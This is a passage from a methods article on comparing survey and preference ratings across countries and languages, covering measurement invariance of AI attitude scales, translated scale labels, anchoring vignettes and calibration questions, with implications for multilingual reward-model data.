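| Same structure | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.989 / 0.109 |
| Same loadings | 0.997 / 0.031 | 0.988 / 0.087 |
| Same loadings except for one statement | 1.000 / 0.007 | not needed |
| Same intercepts | 0.975 / 0.067 | 0.979 / 0.097 |

The AIAS-4 had the same structure in each country, but requiring equal loadings raised the RMSEA too much. Talik and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when they let the loading of the fourth statement, "I think AI technology is positive for humanity", differ between countries. They suggest that people may hold separate attitudes about AI in their own lives and about AI and humanity. Another possible cause is the Polish wording, which adds a second phrase meaning roughly "brings benefits to humanity". Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because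 the statement also correlated less strongly with the other three in the UK (0.73) than in the US (0.79), even though both groups read the same English text.

The assumption of equal intercepts failed by a wider margin, seemingly mainly because of a different statement, "I think I will use AI technology in the future". Americans scored 1.31 points higher than Poles on that statement, but only about half a point higher on the other three, including the one about humanity. The British and Polish averages over all four statements were almost identical, at 5.48 and 5.46, yet Britons scored 0.36 points higher on future use and 0.29 points lower on whether AI would improve their lives.

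The test of the intercepts may also have been too strict. Such a test normally lets the average attitude differ between countries and checks whether that one difference can explain the gaps on all the statements. A test set up this way would have had at most 15 degrees of freedom, the number of restrictions the data can test. Talik and colleagues report 17, which implies that their model held the average attitude equal in all three countries and counted real differences in attitude as misfit. The scale would probably have failed anyway, because the gaps between countries vary so much from statement to statement.

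AILRSE-5 passed narrowly. Requiring equal intercepts lowered its CFI by 0.009, just under the limit of 0.010. Its RMSEA of 0.097 was acceptable only because Oksanen and colleagues used a limit of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.06. Some methodologists recommend this relaxed limit when there are many groups. The AILRSE-5 model that passed has a slightly higher CFI than the AIAS-4 model that failed, but a worse RMSEA, so it doesn't clearly fit better. AIAS-4 failed partly because its fit was nearly perfect before Talik and colleagues added any restrictions, which left more room for the fit to worsen.

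The AILRSE-5 statements are also close to paraphrases of one another, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.88, so people in any one country have little reason to answer one of them differently from the others. The AIAS-4 statements cover life, work, future plans and humanity, and a country's economy or news coverage could easily affect answers to one of these more than the rest.

Sampling probably contributed as well. Oksanen and colleagues ran one online survey in all 12 countries within two months. Talik and colleagues compared Poles from a research company's survey, whose average age was 48, with British and American samples averaging 7 or 8 years younger. The Britons came from Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. Prolific users may well expect to use AI more than other Britons do, which could explain part of the gap on future use.

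Because the questionnaire passed the test, Oksanen and colleagues can compare average scores, which ranged from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil on a scale from 5 to 35. Acquiescence could still be a cause of the differences. All five statements are positive, so a general habit of agreeing would raise the scores on all of them, as in the second version of Y. Japan's low acquiescence in Harzing's study fits this explanation. The Brazilian participants were also more educated and had better access to technology than Brazilians in general, which would raise their confidence whatever their response style.

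### What researchers can do after a failure

The simplest remedy is to let the model's parameters for the problem statements differ between countries, as Talik and colleagues did with one loading, and compare countries on the rest. If we average all four AIAS-4 statements, Americans are 0.71 points more positive than Poles. Without the statement about future use, the gap is 0.50. The smaller figure is better only if the three remaining statements are unbiased, which we can't confirm from the answers. The three are consistent with each other, but the same translation choice or habit of agreeing could have affected them all.

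Freeing statements one by one becomes harder to defend as the number of countries grows. Researchers must make many successive choices using the same data, and *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (Marsh, 2016) doubts that this leads to the simplest or most interpretable model in large studies. Different pairs of countries may also share different sets of unbiased statements, so the gap between Poland and Germany might be estimated from different statements than the gap between Poland and Austria.

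The statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed an automatic alternative, the alignment method, in 2014. It requires only approximate invariance, meaning that small differences in loadings and intercepts may remain everywhere. It first estimates the loadings and intercepts separately in each country. It then sets each country's average attitude and spread of attitudes so that most loadings and intercepts nearly match across countries and only a few differ a lot.

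In the example with the mistranslated statement, Y's answers exceed X's by 0, 0, 2 and 0 points. If the two countries have the same average attitude, one intercept differs by 2. If Y's attitude is half a point higher, three intercepts differ by 0.5 and one by 1.5. The alignment method adds up roughly the square roots of these differences and looks for the smallest total. The total is 1.4 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, so the method estimates no gap in attitude. Like freeing statements by hand, it assumes that most statements are unbiased. Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20% of loadings and intercepts differ noticeably, and later accepted higher shares.

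Bratt applied the method to questions about trust in the European Social Survey, using 546,954 respondents in 39 countries over 11 rounds. The data did not support equal intercepts across countries. Under alignment, fewer than 20% of loadings and intercepts differed for trust in other people, and between 20% and 41% differed for trust in politics. But the corrections hardly changed how countries compared. Plain country averages correlated with the aligned scores at 0.98 or higher in every round, and even averages of a single question correlated with them at about 0.96 or higher.

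These correlations are less reassuring for AI attitudes than they look. Bratt warns that a correlation of 0.98 can hide a large error for one or two countries. In Belgium, the plain averages and aligned scores for political trust over time correlated at only 0.79. Plain averages also made the results look more certain than they were. A bias of 0.2 points is large relative to the 0.7-point gap between Americans and Poles, though it would matter little if countries differed by several points.

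Making comparisons only within countries is more cautious. A questionnaire is more likely to work the same way among people who share a language and answer it under similar conditions. In Bratt's analysis, more than 20% of loadings and intercepts differed over time in only two of 31 countries. Oksanen and colleagues found strict invariance between their Finnish samples and between two surveys of the same Finnish workers. With within-country comparisons, researchers can report how attitudes change in each country, or who holds them. In all 12 countries, for example, people with a more positive view of AI were more confident about learning to use it. Acquiescence may inflate this relationship too, since agreeing with everything raises both scores.

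### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Many methodologists, including Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, hold that comparisons between groups are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue instead that a failed invariance test is weak evidence that people understand the questions differently, and attribute many failures to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends.

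On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation can be as high as 3 when answers average 4, but only about 1.7 when they average 6.5. When answers have so little room to vary, they tend to correlate less strongly across statements, and the loadings can change even if everyone reads the statements the same way. The AILRSE-5 data fit this explanation. Brazil and South Africa had the highest averages, equivalent to 5.7 and 5.6 on the 7-point scale, and the underlying confidence explained about 75% of the variation in their answers, compared with 79% to 87% in the other ten countries.

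Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models built on cut points between labels already address this problem. This answers the narrow point about arithmetic well, but it helps only researchers who use those models, and neither AI study did.

The two sides also disagree about what a questionnaire score is. In the factor model, one attitude causes all the answers, so they should correlate. Welzel and colleagues consider their index of values a sum of parts that need not correlate. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a survey can add up beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more of one do not drink more of the others. An index of support for AI in medicine, policing and schools could work the same way, and a test of correlations would then be irrelevant. Meuleman and colleagues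 object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and ignore how much harder this makes it to check a questionnaire.

Welzel and colleagues propose checking instead whether a country's score relates to other facts about the country as theory predicts. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) argue that their index passes this check even when it fails invariance tests. Meuleman and colleagues consider this reasoning circular, because correlating scores across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable.

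The argument resumed in 2025, when Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* that strict invariance requirements can obscure meaningful differences between countries. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not decide which studies may go ahead, but questions checking countries' scores against outside facts. In its simulations, shifted intercepts usually weakened the correlations between those scores and outside indexes. Bias in the same direction as the real attitude inflated the correlations, while bias in the opposite direction suppressed them.

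AI surveys can have this problem too. A theory may predict more optimism about AI in less developed countries, but the tendency to give high answers that Fischer and colleagues found there could also raise optimism scores. A correlation between lower development and higher optimism therefore can't show that the scores are free of bias.

Bratt cites the psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who take a more moderate position. They regard invariance tests as useful for understanding the data, but not as a substitute for nonstatistical work to show that a questionnaire measures the same thing in each country. An unplanned change in the European Social Survey supports their view. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people completed alone. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and rose again in the next round, while countries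 that kept interviewers saw no such drop. The answers were clearly not comparable, yet the alignment test found fewer unequal loadings and intercepts in that round than in the rounds before and after. This is probably because the lack of an interviewer lowered the answers to all the trust questions together.

Passing a test therefore does not guarantee that scores are comparable, and failing one should not automatically rule out a comparison, because the bias may be small relative to the gap between countries. On the AIAS-4, Americans score 0.71 points higher than Poles with the doubtful statement and 0.50 points higher without it. Reporting both figures would be more informative than reporting only whether the scale passed.

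### Why one score per response is not enough

These tests all compare statements with one another. With four statements, two countries have four gaps in their average answers, and the test checks whether a single difference in attitude can explain them all. One statement isn't enough, because a difference in attitude always explains a single gap perfectly, whatever its true cause. Testing the structure requires even more statements, because a one-factor model ordinarily fits the correlations among three statements perfectly. Bratt therefore had to combine the three questions on trust in people with the three on political trust to get a model that could fail to fit the data.

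Datasets used to train reward models often contain a single overall score for each AI response. If participants in one country give higher scores than those in another, a developer with only that score can't use an invariance test to find out why.

A developer could apply the test to AI responses instead of questionnaire statements if participants in every country rated the same responses, but the test may then count as a failure a disagreement that the developer wants the model to learn. The test would check whether two countries' ratings differ by the same amount on every response. If participants in one country prefer a blunt response and those in another prefer a tactful one, the gaps are unequal and the test fails. The alignment method would treat a rare disagreement of this kind as an exception and leave it out of the comparison.

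A proper test would need several questions about the same quality of the same response, such as whether it solved the participant's problem, was useful and was something the participant would want again. Separate scores for accuracy, politeness and safety would not work, because a response can be accurate and rude. Asking three or four questions about every response would be expensive, but a developer could ask them about a small set shared across countries. If one question showed a much larger gap between countries than the others, the developer would at least know which wording to examine.

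## Translating the words on a rating scale

Verbal anchors are the words or phrases attached to points on a scale, such as "strongly agree". They need as much checking as the questions, because every statement in a questionnaire usually shares them. If a translator picks a stronger or weaker phrase, answers to all the statements can shift together, and researchers using an invariance test may mistake the shift for a difference in attitude.

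### Placing labels on a number line

You can check a translation by asking people how strong each label is. *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages* (Smith, 2004) reports studies that did this in the US, Germany and Japan. The studies also appear in a joint article by Harkness, Mohler and colleagues (2005). Interviewers showed 117 American adults a scale from 0 (totally and completely disagreeing with an idea) to 20 (totally and completely agreeing). They then read out 28 phrases, most from shuffled cards, and asked which number best matched each one. Researchers repeated the task with 221 Germans in 1995 and 405 Japanese in 2001.

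The table shows average placements for some of the English and German pairs. All but one of the German figures come from Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998), in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales*.

| English label | US average | German label | German average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 19.4 | Stimme völlig zu | 19.6 |
| Strongly agree | 18.8 | Stimme voll und ganz zu | 19.9 |
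| Very much agree | 18.5 | Stimme sehr zu | 17.8 |
| Agree a lot | 17.2 | Stimme ziemlich zu | 16.3 |
| Agree | 16.1 | Stimme zu | 17.5 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 9.9 | Stimme weder zu noch lehne ab | 9.8 |

The figure for "stimme zu" comes from Smith. Mohler and colleagues print an average of 19.05, which must be a mistake if their median of 18 is right. At least half the ratings would then be 18 or lower, and with a maximum of 20, the average could not exceed 19.

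The English and German midpoints matched almost perfectly, and "completely agree" came close. Plain "agree" was 1.4 points stronger in German. "Ziemlich" was a poor translation of "a lot" because it weakens the word it modifies. Between 58% and 85% of Germans rated phrases containing it as weaker than the plain word. Across all the phrases, the American and German averages correlated at about 0.99. A correlation this high is to be expected, since the phrases run from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and almost any competent translation would put them in nearly the same order.

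Japanese was harder to match. Two bilingual translators worked separately on about 50 phrases and chose the same wording for only one. On the agreement scale, 9 of 28 Japanese phrases differed from English by a point or more, compared with 6 of 28 German phrases. The strongest Japanese phrases were always milder than the English ones. The midpoint again matched, at 10.0 against 9.9, but "can't choose" averaged 8.3 in Japan and 9.8 in the US. This was partly because some Japanese respondents rated it 0, perhaps to show that it did not belong on the scale.

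These studies have a version of the identification problem from the first section, because people rate the strength of a word on another rating scale. Mohler and colleagues could not tell whether German words are stronger or Germans simply give more extreme numbers. The table suggests that the words account for at least part of the difference. A habit of giving extreme numbers would raise the German figures for both "agree" and "very much agree", but the German figure is higher than the US one for "agree" and lower for "very much agree".

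### Strong labels and familiar labels

Calibration studies measure the strength of labels because fewer people should choose a stronger one. Smith illustrates this with two imaginary populations that have identical opinions. One uses a scale that ends in "completely agree" and "completely disagree", and the other uses "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" instead. In the first population, 17.5% choose one of the end labels, compared with 40% in the second, so the second looks much more extreme. But their average answers differ by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, because the errors at the two ends mostly cancel out.

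*The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels*, by Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner, tested whether people prefer labels that sound natural, whatever their strength. In a pilot study, Dutch speakers rated "volledig eens" ("completely agree") as both stronger and far more familiar than "sterk eens" ("strongly agree"). If strength decides which labels people choose, "volledig eens" should attract fewer answers. In the experiment it attracted more, as expected if familiarity decides.

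Weijters and colleagues randomly assigned 218 Dutch speakers to rate 16 statements on unrelated subjects using a scale whose end points were labelled either "completely" or "strongly". People chose an end point in 28% of answers with "completely" and 19% with "strongly". The strength of the words may still have had some effect, but their familiarity outweighed it.

The label also changed how strongly answers related to other facts about people. Agreement with "I try to avoid food that is high in cholesterol" rose with age in both groups, but more than twice as steeply with the familiar label. Two people 30 years apart would differ by about 1.0 points with "completely" and 0.45 with "strongly". Weijters and colleagues picked this statement because it had the strongest correlation with age, so the label probably matters less for most other statements.

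They then tested six English and six French labels on 982 people in the US, Britain, Canada and France. More familiar labels drew more end-point answers, while a label's strength had no significant effect. But familiarity explained only 14% of the variation between the label averages, and there were clear exceptions. In Britain, for example, "extremely agree" was the least familiar label and drew the most end-point answers. With only about 30 people per label in each group, some of these exceptions are probably due to chance.

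A third study covered 13,520 people in 17 European language groups and measured familiarity by counting search-engine results. Familiarity explained 46% of the variation in how often people chose the end labels over the ones next to them, but this falls to about 34% without the two Dutch-speaking samples and to about 7% without Slovakia as well. The Dutch samples are also doubtful because the measure divides the count for the end label by the count for the plain label. "Eens" also means "once", which inflates the plain label's count and makes "volledig eens" look much rarer than it is. The randomized Dutch experiment is therefore the best evidence that familiarity matters.

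### A worked example

In an invented example, "strongly agree" falls at 9.2 on a line from 0 to 10 in language A and at 8.4 in language B, while "agree" falls at 7 and "neither agree nor disagree" at 5 in both. A researcher who codes "strongly agree" as 5 on a five-point scale in both languages misses the 0.8-point difference in what the label means.

If people choose the nearest label, the cutoff between "agree" and "strongly agree" is halfway between the two, at 8.1 in A and 7.7 in B. Anyone whose judgment falls between these cutoffs is coded 4 in A and 5 in B. If 20% of people are in that range, the average is 0.2 higher in B even though opinions are identical.

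In the next table, one speaker of each language says how far they agree that each of three AI responses is helpful. The speakers all have the same opinion of each response.

| Response | Judgment | Code in A | Code in B | Z-score in A | Z-score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 5 | 5 | +1.22 | +0.71 |
| Second | 7.9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Third | 5.0 | 3 | 3 | −1.22 | −1.41 |

The z-scores still differ, and the person in B now gives the first two responses the same rating. A developer who converts these answers into comparisons gets three from A but only two from B, and later rescaling can't recover the missing one.

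A z-score removes an error only if the error is the same linear change for every item a person rates. For example, badly translated end words on a slider might lead everyone in B to report 0.8 times their judgment plus 1, and z-scores would undo this. Here, only one label has moved, so the error affects responses that people judge at around 8 but not those they judge at around 5. B's public would seem especially enthusiastic about popular responses. The error also changes if some questions use "agree" and others use "important", because each set of labels has its own translation.

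### Remedies and their weaknesses

Replacing most of the words with numbers leaves fewer words to translate, but the labels at the ends remain, and these are the ones Weijters and colleagues found to matter. Numbers also have cultural meanings. Mohler and colleagues warn about lucky and unlucky numbers, school marks, and differences in how familiar people are with two-digit ratings. In German schools, for example, 1 is the best mark and 6 the worst. Even within one country, numbering a scale from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10 can change how people understand a label such as "not at all successful".

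Careful translation can catch phrases that are correct but unnatural. The usual check, back-translation, can miss them. A second translator turns the text back into the original language, and "fortement d'accord" would pass as "strongly agree", although the French normally say "tout à fait d'accord". In a French sample, 13% of answers were at the end points with the literal phrase and 21% with the idiomatic one. Weijters and colleagues, who reported this result, recommend developing both language versions together, so that a team can change the English label if it has no natural equivalent.

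A team can still disagree about the best phrase, as the Japanese translators did, and different teams make different choices. In *Agreement Answer Scale Design for Multilingual Surveys*, Villar (2009) found that features of the labels varied across languages and countries in projects such as the World Values Survey. Shishido, Iwai and Yasuda (2009) note that survey organizations translate agreement labels differently even within one country. Pretesting the labels on a few dozen people may reveal that a phrase sounds odd, but that sample is too small to measure a half-point shift.

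A calibration study can measure such shifts, but it needs a fairly large sample in every language and takes the labels out of their usual scale. When Smith's interviewers presented seven labels from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of" in order, 72% of people gave them steadily rising numbers, but only 37% did when the order was mixed. People evidently use a label's position on the scale as well as its wording, so a correction based on the words alone may go too far. Smith also replaced the codes 1 to 5 with the measured positions in two American surveys, and the correlations between answers hardly changed. That is reassuring for research within one country, but it does not show that averages are comparable between countries.

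Some projects avoid translation by using English for everyone. Weijters and colleagues point out that this works only if all participants are equally fluent. They also cite experiments by de Langhe and colleagues in which people reported stronger emotions when answering in a foreign language, because emotional labels feel weaker in that language. The effect applied only to emotional reactions, so it might alter ratings of how upsetting a response is but not of how accurate it is.

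A developer can also drop the labels and ask people to choose between responses. This avoids having to translate words such as "strongly", but it doesn't record how much people like the response they choose.

### Choices instead of ratings in multilingual AI projects

Most public feedback datasets are in English, so they avoid the problem of translated labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 99% of the comparisons in the 75-country PRISM dataset are in English. In their own dataset, Community Alignment, which comes from Meta, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

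Community Alignment uses choices rather than ratings. Its 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India read four responses to a prompt and picked the one they preferred. The dataset contains 233,319 of these comparisons, and annotators also explained their choice in 44% of them.

Zhang and colleagues used the same method in a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few prompts that made little sense elsewhere, such as one about the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In India, half the participants chose Hindi and half chose English.

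Acquiescence and extreme responding can hardly affect such choices, and no translated label can make one country's answers look stronger. But the translators had to convey the tone of four whole responses instead of the strength of a few words. If one response sounds too formal in Hindi, people may reject it for its style, and the result will look like an Indian preference. Comparing the Hindi and English groups in India could help detect this, but only roughly, because people chose their own language and the two groups probably differ in other ways.

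People's choices also depend on which responses they are shown. Many chatbots give similar answers, so four ordinary responses may offer no real alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four from the same model included a response reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four responses representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

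People who dislike all four responses have no way to show it, even when the responses are varied. The ranking task that Harzing and colleagues gave MBA students had the same limitation. In an earlier exploratory study by Zhang and colleagues, with about 200 people per country, participants could describe a better response if they found none suitable.

The survey found large differences in values within each country but little difference between countries on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional with secular values, and the other contrasts concern for security with self-expression. The national differences in the World Values Survey shrink when people choose instead of rate. Scale use could explain this, but so could the content of the tasks. A person's views on religion or authority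 may matter a great deal in a survey about values and very little when they ask a chatbot for travel advice.

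## Anchoring vignettes and calibration questions

Unlike choices between responses, anchoring vignettes let researchers keep the ratings and separately measure how participants use the scale. Everyone rates the same short descriptions of cases with the labels they use for their own answers, and researchers use those ratings to infer what each person means by a label.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) tried the method on political influence. In 2002, interviewers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, even though Mexican voters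 had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

Respondents then used the same five labels for five imaginary people who lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders consider industrial development more important than water. Moses can't vote and believes nobody in government cares, so he suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues compared people's own answers with their vignette ratings, Mexico ranked above China. The samples were pretests for larger surveys, so the result is better evidence about the people interviewed than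 about the two countries.

### Placing an answer among the vignettes

The simplest correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position among their own vignette ratings. In the table, two invented respondents rate themselves and three of the vignettes from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say").

| | Person M | Person N |
|---|---|---|
| Own say | 2 | 3 |
| Moses | 1 | 3 |
| Jane | 2 | 4 |
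| Alison | 3 | 5 |
| Position of own answer | Equal to Jane | Equal to Moses |
| New code | 4 | 2 |

The new code is 1 for an answer below Moses, 2 for one equal to Moses, 3 for one between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 for one above Alison. N's raw answer is higher than M's, but N rates their own say as only equal to that of a man who can't vote. Mean-centering would set both people's averages to zero. Vignettes can preserve a real difference in level because the reference point is a set of fixed cases instead of the person's own average.

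Ties and inconsistent rankings weaken the method. If N had given both Moses and Jane a 3, N's own 3 could correspond to any code from 2 to 4. Every respondent also has to rate every vignette, which makes the survey longer.

### Estimating the cut points

King and colleagues' second method builds on the threshold model, in which cut points divide a continuous line into labelled segments. It is a version of ordered probit, a standard regression for ordered answers, and it lets the cut points vary:

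perceived level = true level + noise

first cut point = a weighted sum of the person's characteristics

each later cut point = the previous one + exp(another weighted sum)

The characteristics were country, age, sex and education. The exponential is always positive, so it keeps the cut points in order. The model gives each vignette one true level for everybody, so if Chinese respondents attach higher labels than Mexican respondents do to the same vignettes, the model attributes the difference to lower cut points in China.

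Ordinary ordered probit, which uses the same cut points for everyone, put China 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico, while the vignette model put it 0.36 below. For a 40-year-old woman with eight years of schooling, the published estimates imply cut points at about 0.5, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1 in Mexico and −0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.4 in China. Moses is at 0.6 on the same scale and Alison is at 1.3. Without noise, the Mexican woman would rate Moses as having "little say" and Alison "some say", while the Chinese woman would choose "some say" and "a lot of say".

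The model needs vignette ratings from only a random part of the sample, which lowers the cost of the survey. It also handles noise better, and the data were noisy. The five vignettes spanned less than 0.7 on the line, while the noise in each person's perception of a vignette had a standard deviation of almost 0.8, so many people must have ranked some of them in an unexpected order.

The model assigns identical cut points to two Mexican women of the same age and education, even if one gives high labels much more readily than the other. It can therefore correct comparisons between groups, but a developer could not use it to correct each participant's ratings of AI responses.

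### Two assumptions, and how they fail

The method assumes response consistency, meaning that people apply the labels to the vignettes the same way they apply them to themselves. This fails if, for example, someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes sets a higher standard for "a lot of say" when rating themselves. The method also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone perceives the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error. This second assumption failed when King and colleagues pretested health questions in sub-Saharan Africa. Some people judged a person who could run 20 kilometers less healthy than one who could manage only 5, because they thought anyone who would consider running that far had to be peculiar or mentally ill.

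An objective measurement can test the two assumptions together. In surveys in China and Slovakia, King and colleagues asked people how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and gave a random half of the respondents an eye test. The average Chinese respondent saw at 6 meters what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8 meters, compared with 8.0 meters for the average Slovak. Ordinary ordered probit showed almost no difference between the countries' answers. The vignette model estimated that Chinese vision was worse by 0.46 standard deviations. This matches the direction of the eye test result, but the two scales are too different to compare the size of the gap.

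In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues tested vignette equivalence and response consistency separately. If everyone understands two vignettes the same way, the perceived distance between them should not vary systematically with people's characteristics, so such variation is enough to reject vignette equivalence. To test response consistency, they used objective indicators of people's abilities to estimate how people label their own abilities, then checked whether people label the vignettes the same way. Among older people in England, they rejected both assumptions for ratings of cognitive and physical functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition. These assumptions failed within one country and on a fairly concrete subject, so claiming that people in 20 countries understand vignettes about AI the same way would require strong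 evidence.

People within a single culture also use scales differently. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes in three nationally representative surveys in Qatar, whose citizens are exceptionally homogeneous. Qataris' use of scales for economic well-being and political influence differed in important ways by age, sex, education and social class, and ignoring these differences led to misleading conclusions.

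Differences in scale use between countries can also be small. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* used vignettes in nine European countries to study how people place themselves on a left–right scale. Among Western European countries, differences in scale use were relatively small when the researchers defined left and right in terms of policy. A large correction for one topic or pair of countries is therefore little reason to expect a large one for another.

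### Calibration questions

Vignettes leave out most of a person's life, and respondents may fill the gaps with details from their own. Benjamin and colleagues cite this objection from the economist Angus Deaton, who also doubts that people can fully imagine a situation very different from theirs. To address this, Benjamin and colleagues add calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone and which they used to estimate offsets and slopes. These questions leave less to the imagination and don't have to resemble the question under study.

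Their main survey of Americans had 18 of these questions, in groups of three with a low, medium and high case. Half were visual questions asking how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region was on a map of an invented continent. The other half were vignettes about memory, access to information and safety from crime. Respondents answered all 18 on the same 0–100 slider they used to rate their own well-being.

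The estimator for each person is an ordinary regression line. Suppose the average respondent rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, and one person rates them 50, 60 and 70. The line through those points has an intercept of 35 and a slope of 0.5:

person's rating = 35 + 0.5 × average rating

If this person later rates their life satisfaction at 65, the average respondent would rate the same state at (65 − 35) ÷ 0.5 = 60.

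This conversion is too noisy to use on individuals. Even with 18 questions, the standard error of a person's slope averaged 0.27. If chance lowered the estimated slope in the example from 0.5 to 0.23 and the line still passed through the middle circle, the converted rating would be 72 instead of 60. A slope estimated near zero would produce implausibly extreme ratings.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and relationships across many people. To compare groups, they estimate how each person would rate something at the population average and subtract this benchmark from the person's actual rating. If average life satisfaction is 70, the benchmark for the person in the example is 35 + 0.5 × 70 = 70, so the actual rating of 65 is 5 points below it. This avoids dividing by a noisy slope, but the scores still vary too little for people with shallow slopes and too much for people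 with steep ones.

### What the calibration questions revealed

About three-fifths of the variation in scale use came from habits that applied across subjects as different as circles and crime. The rest was specific to the subject, so a correction based on circles would miss some of the differences in how people use the scale to rate chatbots. People's ratings of the visual items had a correlation of only 0.12 with their ratings of their own well-being. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, possibly because their subjects were closer to well-being or because respondents projected their own lives onto them.

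People's scale habits were only partly stable. Over a median gap of seven weeks, about 55% of the variation in their offsets persisted, compared with nearly 90% of the variation in their slopes. A developer who estimates a participant's offset once and reuses it months later may therefore correct for a habit that has changed.

The measured demographic traits explained only 7% of the variation in offsets and 14% in slopes. Adjusting for scale use hardly changed the estimated relationship between life satisfaction and traits such as age or income, but it changed several results for freedom from anxiety, which had a lower average. Life satisfaction averaged near 70, and different groups gave similar ratings to calibration items with averages near that level. Their ratings diverged on items that averaged near 55.

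As a check, respondents rated how tall they were on the 0–100 scale and separately gave their height in feet and inches. The standardized coefficient linking the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after adjustment, and the coefficient for weight rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of this improvement comes from removing random error as well as correcting for scale use, because the adjusted calculation divides by an estimated standard deviation that excludes that error.

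In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), well-being researchers Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati publicly review the paper, and both rate it 95 out of 100. Prati's main concern is cost, since it is unclear how well the correction works with only the two or three questions a real survey could afford. He suspects cost also explains why few large surveys have adopted vignettes in 20 years. Kaiser asks for a direct comparison with the older vignette models. He also doubts whether one question can meet both of the method's main requirements, because people are more likely to see a circle the same way but more likely to use the scale consistently on a question close to the survey's subject.

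Kaiser (2026) returned to the paper in slides from March, *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. He considers the small change in the regression results good news if it holds broadly, but asks whether it would hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys. The lack of evidence from other cultures is the biggest gap for anyone comparing countries. The forthcoming version adds a large representative sample, but it is also American.

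Kaiser also suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results stay the same, people probably perceive the questions in roughly the same way. This check would not detect a misunderstanding that affects all the questions equally.

### When the steps on the scale are unequal

Calibration questions put everyone on the average respondent's scale, but they don't show that the steps on that scale are equal. If everyone squeezes strong approval into the top few points in the same way, their calibration answers will agree perfectly and the distortion will remain.

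*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, by Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur, tests how much unequal steps between answers could matter. Their experiments found mild unevenness, and they took its upper end as the limit of what is plausible. They then reproduced 1,601 regressions from 72 economics papers on well-being and looked for the least uneven scale that would reverse the sign of each result. About 20% of the results changed sign under some plausible spacing of the answers. The share rises to about 60% with any spacing that keeps the answers in order.

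The sign of the difference between two countries' average ratings can change if the answers aren't evenly spaced. Suppose everyone in country S rates a proposal 3 out of 5, while half the people in country T give it a 2 and half give it a 5. T has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But if the five answers really stand for 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, S averages 4 and T still averages 3.5.

The reversal is possible because S has more people at 3 or above, while T has more at 4 or above. If one country has at least as large a share as the other at or above every point on the scale, and a larger share at some point, no respacing can reverse their order. The organizer of a consultation can check this from the published percentages without asking extra questions. This check covers only the spacing of the answers, so the comparison could still be misleading if the countries use the scale differently.

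The relative sizes of effects are much less reliable than their signs. On the raw scale, a move from 2 to 3 is as large as a move from 4 to 5, but with the spacing in the example it is four times as large. In the reproduced studies, the estimated importance of unemployment relative to income could vary by a factor of ten under plausible spacings. Statistical significance was also sensitive to the spacing, especially for results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Kaiser and Lepinteur found similar rates of sign reversal in 411 regressions on subjects such as trust, risk and politics.

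This matters for training methods that use the sizes of rewards, because the order of two average ratings is usually more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

### What would a vignette about AI look like?

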